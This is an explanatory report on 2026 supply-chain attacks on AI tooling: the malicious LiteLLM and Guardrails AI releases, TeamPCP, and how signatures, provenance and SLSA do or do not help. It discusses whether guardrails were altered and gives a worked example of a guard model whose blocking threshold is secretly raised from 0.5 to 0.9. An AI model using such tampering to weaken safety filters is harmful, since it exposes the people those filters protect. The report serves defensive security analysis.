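The number of downloads also supports PyPI's longer window. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and it estimates that people and build systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 malicious downloads, even if every installation took the newest version. SOCRadar's higher estimate of 3.4 million downloads a day would still give only about 94,000. The morning of 24 March may have been busier than average, but the longer window explains the total without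 that assumption. From the same figures, PyPI calculates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned.

*LiteLLM Backdoor* puts the quarantine at 13:25 UTC, which fits PyPI's figure almost exactly if PyPI started counting at the second release. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives 5.5 hours because it counts until the files were deleted at about 16:00. LiteLLM tells users to suspect any installation up to that time. This is sensible advice, because a company that searched its records for only the first 40 minutes could well miss an infection.

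### What the malware stole, and whether it changed any guardrails

The malware collected the credentials on each machine, including cloud keys, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers and keys to AI models. It encrypted the credentials and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. If that failed, it could create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the stolen data there, so some victims may have unknowingly published their secrets. It also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and left a backdoor that checked for further programs to run.

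LiteLLM and PyPI both describe a theft. Neither they nor the later analyses by CloudSEK and SOCRadar report any change to guardrails or logs. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, says that the malicious code also "intercepted model traffic". Nothing in LiteLLM's or PyPI's account supports this. Intercepting traffic would be a serious breach of privacy, but it would not by itself make a guardrail approve something it should block.

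The attackers could probably have interfered with guardrails. In both versions they put code into a central file of the gateway program, and the backdoor would have let them send more code later. So although the original malware left guardrails alone, a victim can't be sure that its own still work. LiteLLM's advice to affected users mostly covers replacing keys. SOCRadar also recommends rebuilding infected systems from clean copies, which would remove any altered guardrail code.

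The campaign made money from stolen credentials, which may be why nobody has reported sabotage of this kind. An extortionist would earn little by switching off a bank's content filter but could sell a stolen cloud key the same day.

### How many organisations lost data

Nobody knew the scale of the theft until August 2026, when security companies obtained files that the attackers had captured. CloudSEK published its analysis on 11 August. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) gave a separate count on 12 August, and SOCRadar examined individual records on 13 August. Australian police gave a much lower estimate at a press conference on 27 August, transcribed in *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (ramimac, 2026).

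| Figure | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK | Companies that may have been exposed |
| 434,000 | CloudSEK | Captured files, which its report calls pipelines |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Company web domains linked to 118,829 of the files |
| 2,188 | SOCRadar | Organisations with a record in the data it examined |
| More than 1,000 | Australian police | Organisations that the group's code may have compromised |

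The figure of 434,000 has caused the most confusion. CloudSEK's report gives it as the number of pipelines "potentially exposed", and TechRadar described them as compromised. CloudSEK then told The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and thefts of data. One file corresponds roughly to one run of one job, and a busy pipeline may run the same job many times a day. Hudson Rock's exact total is 433,909 files.

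A headline in The Hacker News gives a lower figure of 2,100 organisations, but the article itself gives more than 2,500. The headline may reflect the same 2,188 records that SOCRadar examined. SOCRadar attributes the gap between the two totals to records that do not clearly identify an organisation.

Most of these organisations probably did not lose their data through LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that the attackers had collected files from 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95 percent) before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM releases. The earliest file dates from 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, had tied all 2,488 of Hudson Rock's organisations to "one 40-minute window", but SOCRadar's dates contradict this. SOCRadar still attributes the whole total to LiteLLM in its headline.

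The figure of 103 is also unreliable as a count of LiteLLM's victims. Some organisations that lost data through Trivy may also have lost data through LiteLLM, and SOCRadar describes the data as a partial sample. The figure seems low compared with 119,000 downloads, but one company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times.

An organisation's presence on one of these lists does not show that anyone used its credentials. SOCRadar rates 56 percent of its records as high confidence, which means only that the file very probably came from that organisation's systems. The list has 2,242 pipeline runs for Volkswagen but no stolen secrets. Files are also easily matched to the wrong organisation. Hudson Rock gives the example of a file that contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but server names belonging to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contain working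 passwords but nothing that identifies their owners, so those owners will not appear on any list.

The evidence is stronger for a few victims. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the account.

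In August, after the malicious packages were gone, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked, according to TechRadar. The organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. SOCRadar counted 157 organisations whose files contained keys to OpenAI's models.

### The arrests in Australia

Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. Police alleged that both belonged to a syndicate that hid malicious code in open-source software, stole more than half a million credentials and took at least 300 gigabytes of data. The transcript of the press conference is the fullest official account. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the men face 14 charges in total and are alleged to have been "principal participants".

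An FBI representative at the press conference called one of the men TeamPCP's alleged leader. When a journalist asked the Australian commander, Graeme Marshall, to confirm this, he said only that police would allege both were members. The officials declined to name the software involved, but the FBI representative connected the arrest to a large supply-chain attack in March and referred companies to the bureau's earlier warning. *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (FBI, 2026), the warning in question, says that the group targeted widely used developer and security tools. The men first appeared in court that day and had not been convicted.

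The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP is "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with no single operator. In May the group offered a $1,000 prize to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with its published code. The FBI said in August that it was investigating other people in several countries.

### LiteLLM's plan for safer releases

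LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions after the attack and replaced every credential that the malicious scanner might have reached. It hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. It also compared its 20 most recent PyPI releases with the source code, searched them for traces of the malware, and found them all clean. LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March.

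One of the four main changes that Dholakia and Jaff promised was to give the pipeline separate environments for security scans, for publishing and for two kinds of tests. This directly addresses the fault that TeamPCP exploited, because a malicious scanner could then read only what the scanning environment contains.

LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's *Trusted Publishers* system, which replaces stored publishing keys with a temporary key that the registry gives an approved pipeline for each release. PyPI points out that an attacker who steals such a key has to use it at once. The system offers less protection if the attacker controls the pipeline itself.

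LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images, so that users could check that a release came from LiteLLM even if someone had stolen its registry passwords. The check helps only the users who run it, and only while attackers don't control the release pipeline. In October 2026, after a separate attack, LiteLLM's own pipeline published another malicious version.

LiteLLM's last promise was to wait before installing new versions of its own dependencies, so that other people have time to find any malware. PyPI recommends the same to everyone and gives three days as an example. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. Waiting might not have helped against the moved Trivy tags, since the code behind a tag can change while its version number stays the same. LiteLLM's promise to pin its tools to hashes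 was meant to address that risk.

A waiting period also delays fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a vulnerability scanner and let urgent security fixes skip the wait. Developers who follow this advice have to make sure the scanner can't access their publishing keys.

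## What signatures and provenance records prove

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and stopped storing a publishing key for PyPI. Both changes give users better evidence of where a release came from. Users can use this evidence to detect a file that was swapped after its release or came from the wrong place, but only if they know what they should find.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

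Signing starts with the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces hashes usually displayed as 64 characters. The hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273. Changing the 1 to a 0 produces a hash that begins 5feceb66. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

To check a file, a user needs the correct hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A signature solves part of this problem. The publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a file, the publisher's software hashes it and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. The user's software hashes the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash. The check fails if the file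 has changed or if a different private key made the signature.

Users still have to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe for years. Many projects found this too much trouble. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system. It dropped the feature because few maintainers uploaded signatures and many of the signatures could not be verified.

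### How Sigstore replaces the long-lived key

Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, lets developers sign software without keeping a private key. A developer logs in with an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who they are. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's identity and typically expires after ten minutes. The program signs the file's hash, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and no longer needs the private key. An automated pipeline can sign software the same way, using a token that identifies the pipeline instead of a person.

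The certificate expires within minutes, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so a user can still check the signature years later. Nobody can delete or rewrite an entry without being detected.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* slightly overstates the protection when it says the log helps people monitor signatures, so that a rogue insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it. An insider with the right access could still get a valid signature. The signature would appear in the log, where the company could see it, but it may go unnoticed if nobody there is watching.

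### Trusted Publishing and the npm flaw

Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM now uses on PyPI, relies on a similar token. npm has offered it to all maintainers since July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file (a list of automated steps) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

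npm also publishes a *provenance attestation* with each release made this way. This is a signed record of the source and the build system that produced the package.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Bloom Security found in this arrangement. npm identified the approved repository by name and did not check the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the token. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. A stranger who registered that name could then publish new versions of the package without stealing anything.

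Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million monthly downloads between them. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw applied only when maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing but nobody had yet published the package from the approved repository. GitHub retires some popular repository names to prevent reuse, and Bloom left packages tied to those names out of its count.

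Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new Trusted Publishing setup would expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer used it to publish. The first successful release now ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. According to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether this also applies to setups that maintainers had used before the change, and Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

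A package hijacked in this way would have carried a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends that users compare the repository in the attestation with the one they expect, which exposes a package built from an unofficial copy of the code. That comparison could have missed the hijack, because the attacker's repository had taken over the name some users expected. Those users would have needed to compare the permanent numbers instead.

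### What the SLSA levels promise

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard for protecting software from tampering on its way from source code to finished package. Its levels are grouped into *tracks*, and SLSA's *Build* describes the four levels of the build track.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
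| 1 | A record of how the build system made the package | Honest mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build system that makes and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build system that separates builds and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build as well |

Level 3 addresses a weakness like the one in LiteLLM's old pipeline, where a scanner could read the publishing key. At this level, a malicious tool that runs as a build step cannot get the key that signs the provenance record. But it might still alter the software during the build. The record would then be genuine and correctly name the official source and build system.

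Each level also applies to only one package, so a guardrail library can reach level 3 while depending on packages at level 0. SLSA's stated reason is that a project would otherwise have to wait for all its dependencies to reach a level before it could reach that level itself. Users can check each dependency separately.

SLSA (2025) added a Source track in version 1.2, released in November 2025. Level 1 requires a version control system, which records changes to the source code. Level 2 requires a reliable history of who changed what, and level 3 requires the system to enforce the project's own rules. At level 4, two trusted people must approve every change to protected parts of the code. SLSA's developers are working on two more tracks, for dependencies and for the build environment.

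The Source track would have helped with parts of the earlier cases. TeamPCP sent malicious code to users of Trivy's GitHub Action by moving tags, and the track requires projects to stop anyone from moving or deleting them. An attacker with administrator rights might switch this protection off, but the gap should then appear in the project's source records.

Even the second reviewer required by SLSA level 4 might not have stopped Jia Tan, because XZ Utils' other maintainer apparently did not notice the sabotage of the sandbox. SLSA also deliberately allows contributors to use pseudonyms, since many honest open-source developers do. A perfect source record for XZ Utils would have shown that Jia Tan made the changes, which was already public.

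### Bills of materials, and the question that remains

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions and licences. SLSA compares it to the list of ingredients on food. Companies use these lists mainly to find components with known vulnerabilities and to check that they are following the licences.

An SBOM is most useful after someone has found a problem. On 24 March 2026, a company with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, including copies installed as a dependency of MLflow or another tool. The same SBOMs would not have helped the company predict the attack a day earlier, and even one made during the attack would have listed the malicious release as an ordinary component with a name and version number.

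Provenance records are a poor substitute for an SBOM because they describe the build in broad terms and may leave out some dependencies. They can, however, make an SBOM more trustworthy by recording how it was produced.

| Question | What answers it | What the user has to know or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged? | A hash | The correct hash, from a place the attacker doesn't control |
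| Who signed it? | A signature | Which signer to expect |
| From which source and build was it made? | A provenance attestation | The right source and build system |
| What does it contain? | A bill of materials | That the list is complete and honest |
| Is the code harmless? | None of these | Somebody has to review and test the code |

Compromised software can still be signed or have valid provenance. In September 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that a compromised npm package had valid provenance. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed a malicious release.

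### Uploads from outside the pipeline

Provenance records work best when an attacker steals a publishing key and bypasses the official build. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools. Attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded Codecov's software. A provenance check would have shown that the file did not come from the expected source and build system.

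The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were similar, if LiteLLM is right that the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. The attackers had a publishing key, but the key alone would not have let them produce a provenance record from a well-protected build system, so users could have rejected the releases for lacking one.

That defence would have required LiteLLM to publish provenance with every earlier release, because a missing record is suspicious only if users expect one. It would also have required users' installation software to check for the record and refuse to continue without it. SLSA suggests that package registries could do this checking for all users by rejecting any upload that did not come from the project's official repository.

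### Releases that differ from the public source

The backdoored XZ Utils download had a genuine signature, but it contained a build script that the public repository lacked. A trusted build system that worked only from the repository would have left the script out, and the backdoor would not have reached the finished program. The attacker, Jia Tan, would have had to put the script in the repository, where other people had a better chance of noticing it, or find another way to trigger the backdoor.

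The backdoor's main code was hidden in test files. A provenance record would have traced those files to the repository but would not have shown what they were for, so it would not have helped.

SLSA lists event-stream as another release that did not match its source. The attackers published a malicious version of a dependency, flatmap-stream, without making the same change in its public code. SLSA says its standard would have prevented this method if every dependency had followed it. That condition is demanding in practice, because flatmap-stream was a new and obscure package that the attackers controlled. They could have put the malicious code in its repository and built the package properly from there.

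A build is *reproducible* if the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Outsiders can then check a published file by building the software themselves and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of Debian passed such a test. The test does not detect a backdoor already present in the source files, so someone who rebuilt XZ Utils from Jia Tan's download would have reproduced the backdoor.

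### How a model becomes one signed manifest

AI models are awkward to sign because they are large and consist of several files. Besides the weights, a model usually has configuration files and a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units that the model processes. If a publisher signed each file separately, a user could end up with files from different versions, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason for signing the files together.

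OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for signing AI models. Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer led its development through an OpenSSF working group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and the working group turned the signature format into a formal specification later that year.

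The signing program hashes every file in the model and lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*. It can split very large files into pieces and hash several pieces at once. It then signs the manifest, which is tiny compared with the model. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, along with the certificate or public key that users need to check them. It doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works with any model format. A manifest can also cover datasets, according to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

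Publishers can sign a model with Sigstore or with keys and certificates that they manage themselves. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity that should have signed the model, such as an email address, and the company that should have confirmed that identity. To verify other signatures, the user needs the publisher's public key or a certificate that they already trust. The user can't safely rely on the signature file alone for this information, because an attacker can make a valid signature file with their own identity in it.

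The user's program first checks the signature on the manifest and the identity of the signer. It then hashes the files on the user's computer and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

### A guard model with one changed byte

Suppose a bank uses a *guard model*, a small AI model that scores messages for harmfulness. The model consists of three files, including a settings file that tells the bank's software to block any message that scores 0.5 or more. After the publisher signs the model, somebody changes the 0.5 to 0.9. The software still blocks the most extreme messages, so it appears to work, but it now lets through every message that scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

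The bank verifies the model before loading it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the bank's copy | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 88c0 | 88c0 | Yes |
| Settings | b27d | 41e9 | No |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the settings file no longer matches it, so the check fails. In a similar example with a real model, IBM's Granite, Red Hat deletes the configuration file after signing, and the verification program reports an error.

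An attacker could also edit the manifest, replacing b27d with 41e9. All three files would then match, but the publisher's signature would no longer be valid for the manifest. If the attacker signed the new manifest, that signature would be valid, but the signer would not be the publisher. A bank that had never specified whose signature it expected would accept the model.

Even a careful bank would see no error in two cases. In the first, the publisher signed only the weights and left the settings file out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often leave templates and configuration files unsigned, and recommends signing the whole bundle. In the second, the publisher set the threshold to 0.9 before signing, by mistake, on purpose or because somebody had broken into its systems. The bank would have exactly the file the publisher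 signed, so it would need to test the filter with harmful messages to find the problem.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Users should ideally verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The bank's software also has to refuse to load the guard model when a check fails, rather than fail open by logging the error and carrying on.

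### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. CoSAI says that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and NVIDIA confirms that it signs models as part of its publishing process. Customers still have to verify the signatures themselves.

After the specification came out, HiddenLayer wrote that Google was working on a prototype. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the websites that host models and the software that developers use to train them, so that developers would sign models automatically without changing their code.

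Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with their own keys, but research from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2 percent of its models used this feature. The figure is old and concerns a different system from OMS, but it suggests that few publishers will sign if signing takes extra work.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that supply-chain attacks on open models are already happening and that publishers should sign models with Sigstore now. They respond to one objection, that AI tools are changing too quickly for a standard to be worthwhile, by arguing that websites such as Hugging Face could adopt signing without waiting for every training tool to support it.

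The other objection to signing is the time it takes, which the researchers measured. The largest model they signed, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took up 2,276 gigabytes. Hashing it took about 32 minutes on their computer, and signing the result added less than a second. For a 30-gigabyte model, the whole process took about a second and a half. Time is therefore a weak reason for a publisher not to sign. Users have to hash the files again to verify them, though, and half an hour might matter to an operator that needs to start a very large model quickly, although guard models are usually much smaller.

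Much of the case for model signing comes from its developers. Mihai Maruseac of Google chairs the OpenSSF working group, is an editor of CoSAI's paper, and co-wrote the ICML paper, so agreement among the group and the two papers should not count as three independent endorsements.

### Copies that the original signature does not cover

Even if a developer signs a model, people may run a different file. Many download a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. An outside volunteer or company often makes this copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature can't cover it.

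Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies in GGUF, a popular format on Hugging Face. Two had no model file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file in a controlled way and check it against the original.

A score of zero was almost inevitable because GGUF has no place to record the computer and software settings that affect the result, so the score doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with the copies. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. The published information was not enough to recreate the main type of file they tried, but after they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files came out identical on one common type of processor.

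The maker of a converted copy could sign it, but a dishonest maker could also sign a sabotaged one. CoSAI recommends that the signature on a new model refer back to the signature on the model it came from, which would record who claims to have made the copy and from what. Liu and Tsai argue that users also need a way to repeat the conversion and get the same file. A signature on a quantised guard model doesn't rule out sabotage either, so an operator may find it simplest to quantise the signed original in-house.

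### Signed claims about tests and training data

CoSAI wants signatures to cover more than files, and its paper describes three kinds of signed claim. An *integrity claim* gives a model's hash, and a *provenance claim* describes how the model was made and from what. The third kind can cover any other property, such as the model's score on a safety test. A company could then set its software to reject any model without a good enough score from a tester the company trusts.

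A signature on a test score prevents anyone from changing it later and shows who vouches for it, but not that the score is right. CoSAI accepts this and says that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever made it. By then they may have been relying on the model for months. The tester may also have signed the false score in good faith, if a compromised evaluation harness produced it.

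Meiklejohn and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied the idea to training data. In their design, a developer publishes a short code calculated from the whole dataset and can later prove whether a particular document was in it, without revealing the rest. This could help settle a copyright dispute, for example. But the developer could calculate the code from one dataset and train the model on another. The researchers suggest closing this gap with secure hardware that monitors training or with mathematical proofs, though existing proofs are too slow or too large for big models.

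## The malicious release of the Guardrails AI library in May 2026

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library that checks AI models' answers. The release was part of a much larger campaign in which some malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations.

### What the library does

Guardrails AI is a guardrail library, so it runs inside the customer's own application. Developers use it with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to check that answers are safe and have the right format. Each check is called a *validator*. One might look for phone numbers in an answer, and another for insults. If an answer fails, the application can reject it or ask the model to try again.

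Developers install the library from PyPI, but they can add validators from Guardrails Hub, the project's own collection. When a developer installs a validator, the library fetches its description from the Hub, and this description can name a script to run after the installation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the library ran this script without properly checking it. Anyone who could publish a malicious validator on the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists this flaw for versions up to 0.6.7. The attackers in May did not need this flaw because they published the malicious release on PyPI.

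### The release and its discovery

OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, says that the malicious version, 0.10.1, appeared at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the whole project. Until PyPI lifted the quarantine, users had to install the last safe version, 0.10.0, from GitHub.

The advisory warns anyone who installed version 0.10.1 "on May 11, 2026". In UTC, which many servers use for their logs, the release appeared at about 1 a.m. on 12 May. A company that searched UTC logs only for 11 May would miss every affected installation.

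SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) gives the most detailed analysis. SafeDep, a security company, got a copy of the malicious version from a site that mirrors PyPI and compared it with version 0.10.0. The attackers had added 15 lines to one file. Whenever an application on Linux loaded the library, these lines downloaded a second program from the attackers' website and ran it. The lines were not disguised, so anyone who read the file could see what the code did. But an automated scanner that installed the package without loading it would have detected nothing suspicious.

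SafeDep could not recover the second program before the website went offline. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) says that the package steals credentials, spreads to other packages it can reach and tries to remain on the machine. A malicious release of the Python library of Mistral AI, a French model developer, appeared the same night and downloaded a program with the same file name. Mistral AI's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), says that this program collected credentials. Users of Guardrails AI probably faced the same theft. They may also have risked losing their files, because LiteLLM reports that the program in Mistral's library had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything on machines in certain regions.

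The Guardrails AI project told anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised and to replace every credential accessible from it. The project also said it would cancel all keys to Guardrails Hub and to Snowglobe, another of its services, at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 13 May. By early June it had released a safe version, 0.10.2.

### How the attacker could publish it

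Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, an analysis by another security company, summarises the project's explanation of the attack. The attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token, which lets a program act on the employee's behalf, and used it to start automated workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. The workflows exposed secrets that the project used to release software, and the attacker used those secrets to publish version 0.10.1.

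The day after the release, SafeDep wrote that nobody had triggered the library's release workflow and that it did not know where the publishing credentials had come from. The two accounts are compatible if the attacker got a publishing key from other workflows and then uploaded the file directly to PyPI. It is still unclear how the attacker stole the employee's token. The campaign's npm malware collected GitHub tokens, so the employee may have installed an infected package earlier that day, but this is a guess.

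PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) had warned of a similar method eight months earlier. Attackers altered workflows on GitHub to steal publishing keys stored there. They got some keys but do not seem to have used them on PyPI.

Mistral AI already used Trusted Publishing, which needs no stored key, for its Python library. But according to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), the malicious upload bypassed the normal release pipeline, and the repository has no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The attackers may have used an older publishing key, since switching to Trusted Publishing on PyPI does not cancel a project's existing keys. A project that switches should also delete its old keys.

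### Advisories that disagree

Companies often use vulnerability databases to decide which software to replace, but the databases have conflicting entries for this attack. The official record, CVE-2026-45758, is MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). It came out on 5 June, gives the same date and time as the project's advisory, and lists only version 0.10.1 as affected.

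GitLab's page on the library has one entry that matches this account and one that conflicts with it. The conflicting entry dates the attack to 19 May and attributes the malicious code to "a compromised npm maintainer account". It also mentions charting software, which is unrelated to Guardrails AI. The same text appears in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Antv/G package*, which covers a real charting package. The text fits the attack described in Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026), in which attackers used one maintainer's npm account on 19 May to publish malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes.

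GitLab, or a database it draws on, seems to have attached the description of that attack to Guardrails AI by mistake, so the entry is poor evidence of a second compromise. Its advice to clear npm's cache and delete a folder that npm creates is also of little use to Python users.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) has a different error. It marks every version up to 0.10.1 as affected, but its list of individual versions includes the safe 0.10.0 and omits 0.10.1. A scanner that relied on this list could flag the version the project recommends and miss the malicious one.

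### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

Security companies call the wider campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, after the earlier Shai-Hulud attack on npm. The malware is a *worm*, a program that spreads by copying itself from one victim to the next. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish malicious versions of their packages. SafeDep found that it also added settings files to victims' projects that ran the malware when another developer opened the project in a particular code editor or AI coding assistant.

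SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The largest groups were 65 packages from UiPath, which makes automation software, and 42 from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the campaign had been linked to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises. The website that supplied the second program to Guardrails AI users also displayed a message signed with the group's name.

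SafeDep thinks the attackers wanted to reach as many developers as possible, whatever kind of software those developers wrote. The choice of targets suggests that the attackers were not especially interested in AI safety. A guardrail library was useful to them because it often runs on machines that hold cloud credentials and keys to AI models.

### Why the malicious npm packages had valid provenance

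TanStack published its packages through an automated pipeline, with a provenance attestation for each release. On 11 May the attackers used that pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). These versions also had valid attestations.

According to SLSA (2026), one of TanStack's workflows automatically ran code that outsiders had proposed and gave it the access of a trusted part of the project. The attackers used this to put malicious files in a *cache*, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. The release workflow later loaded those files. The malicious code then stole the temporary token that identified the workflow and used it to sign and publish the packages.

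The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the GitHub service that ran it, but they did not show that the workflow had loaded malicious files from a cache. Anyone who followed the usual advice to compare the listed repository with the expected one would have found nothing wrong.

Several reports said that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA's build level 3, but the SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Level 3 requires builds to be isolated from each other, including their caches, and prevents build steps from accessing the signing secrets. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but these rules do forbid what happened at TanStack. They would not have fixed the workflow that first let the attackers in, because SLSA does not assess whether a project has configured its workflows safely. Attackers could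 use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials directly.

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test found a problem, but by then the packages had already been published with the stolen token. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, though it accepts that such an alert would not be a complete defence. The standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether a run succeeded.

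The malicious files were in the cache that TanStack's workflows shared, so an outsider who rebuilt the packages from the same source would not have included them. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, comparing the rebuilt packages with the published ones would have revealed the tampering.

Provenance would have been more useful against the malicious Python releases. The attackers bypassed the release pipeline at Mistral AI and seem to have done the same at Guardrails AI. Users could have rejected both uploads, as well as the LiteLLM releases in March, if their software had required a provenance record.

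The problem with npm attestations recurred in August 2026, when attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the worm could by then republish itself on a wider range of registries, which included npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. TeamPCP had published the worm's code in May, so different people may have carried out the August attack.

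The worm was also searching for secrets in more places. In September, The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that it searched 469 locations on a victim's machine, including the settings of AI tools.

### Whether the attack changed any validators

The public evidence suggests that the malicious release was meant to steal credentials. SafeDep and Gurucul each compared it with the previous version of Guardrails AI and found changes in only one file, so the checking code was the same in both versions. An application that used the malicious version, 0.10.1, would probably have kept blocking the same answers as before while the second program searched the machine for credentials.

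This comparison covers the package as users downloaded it, not what happened on their machines afterwards. Neither company reports examining the validators on an infected machine. Gurucul points out that the attackers could replace the second program at any time without publishing another version of the library. Even a recovered copy of that program might therefore not have shown what every victim received.

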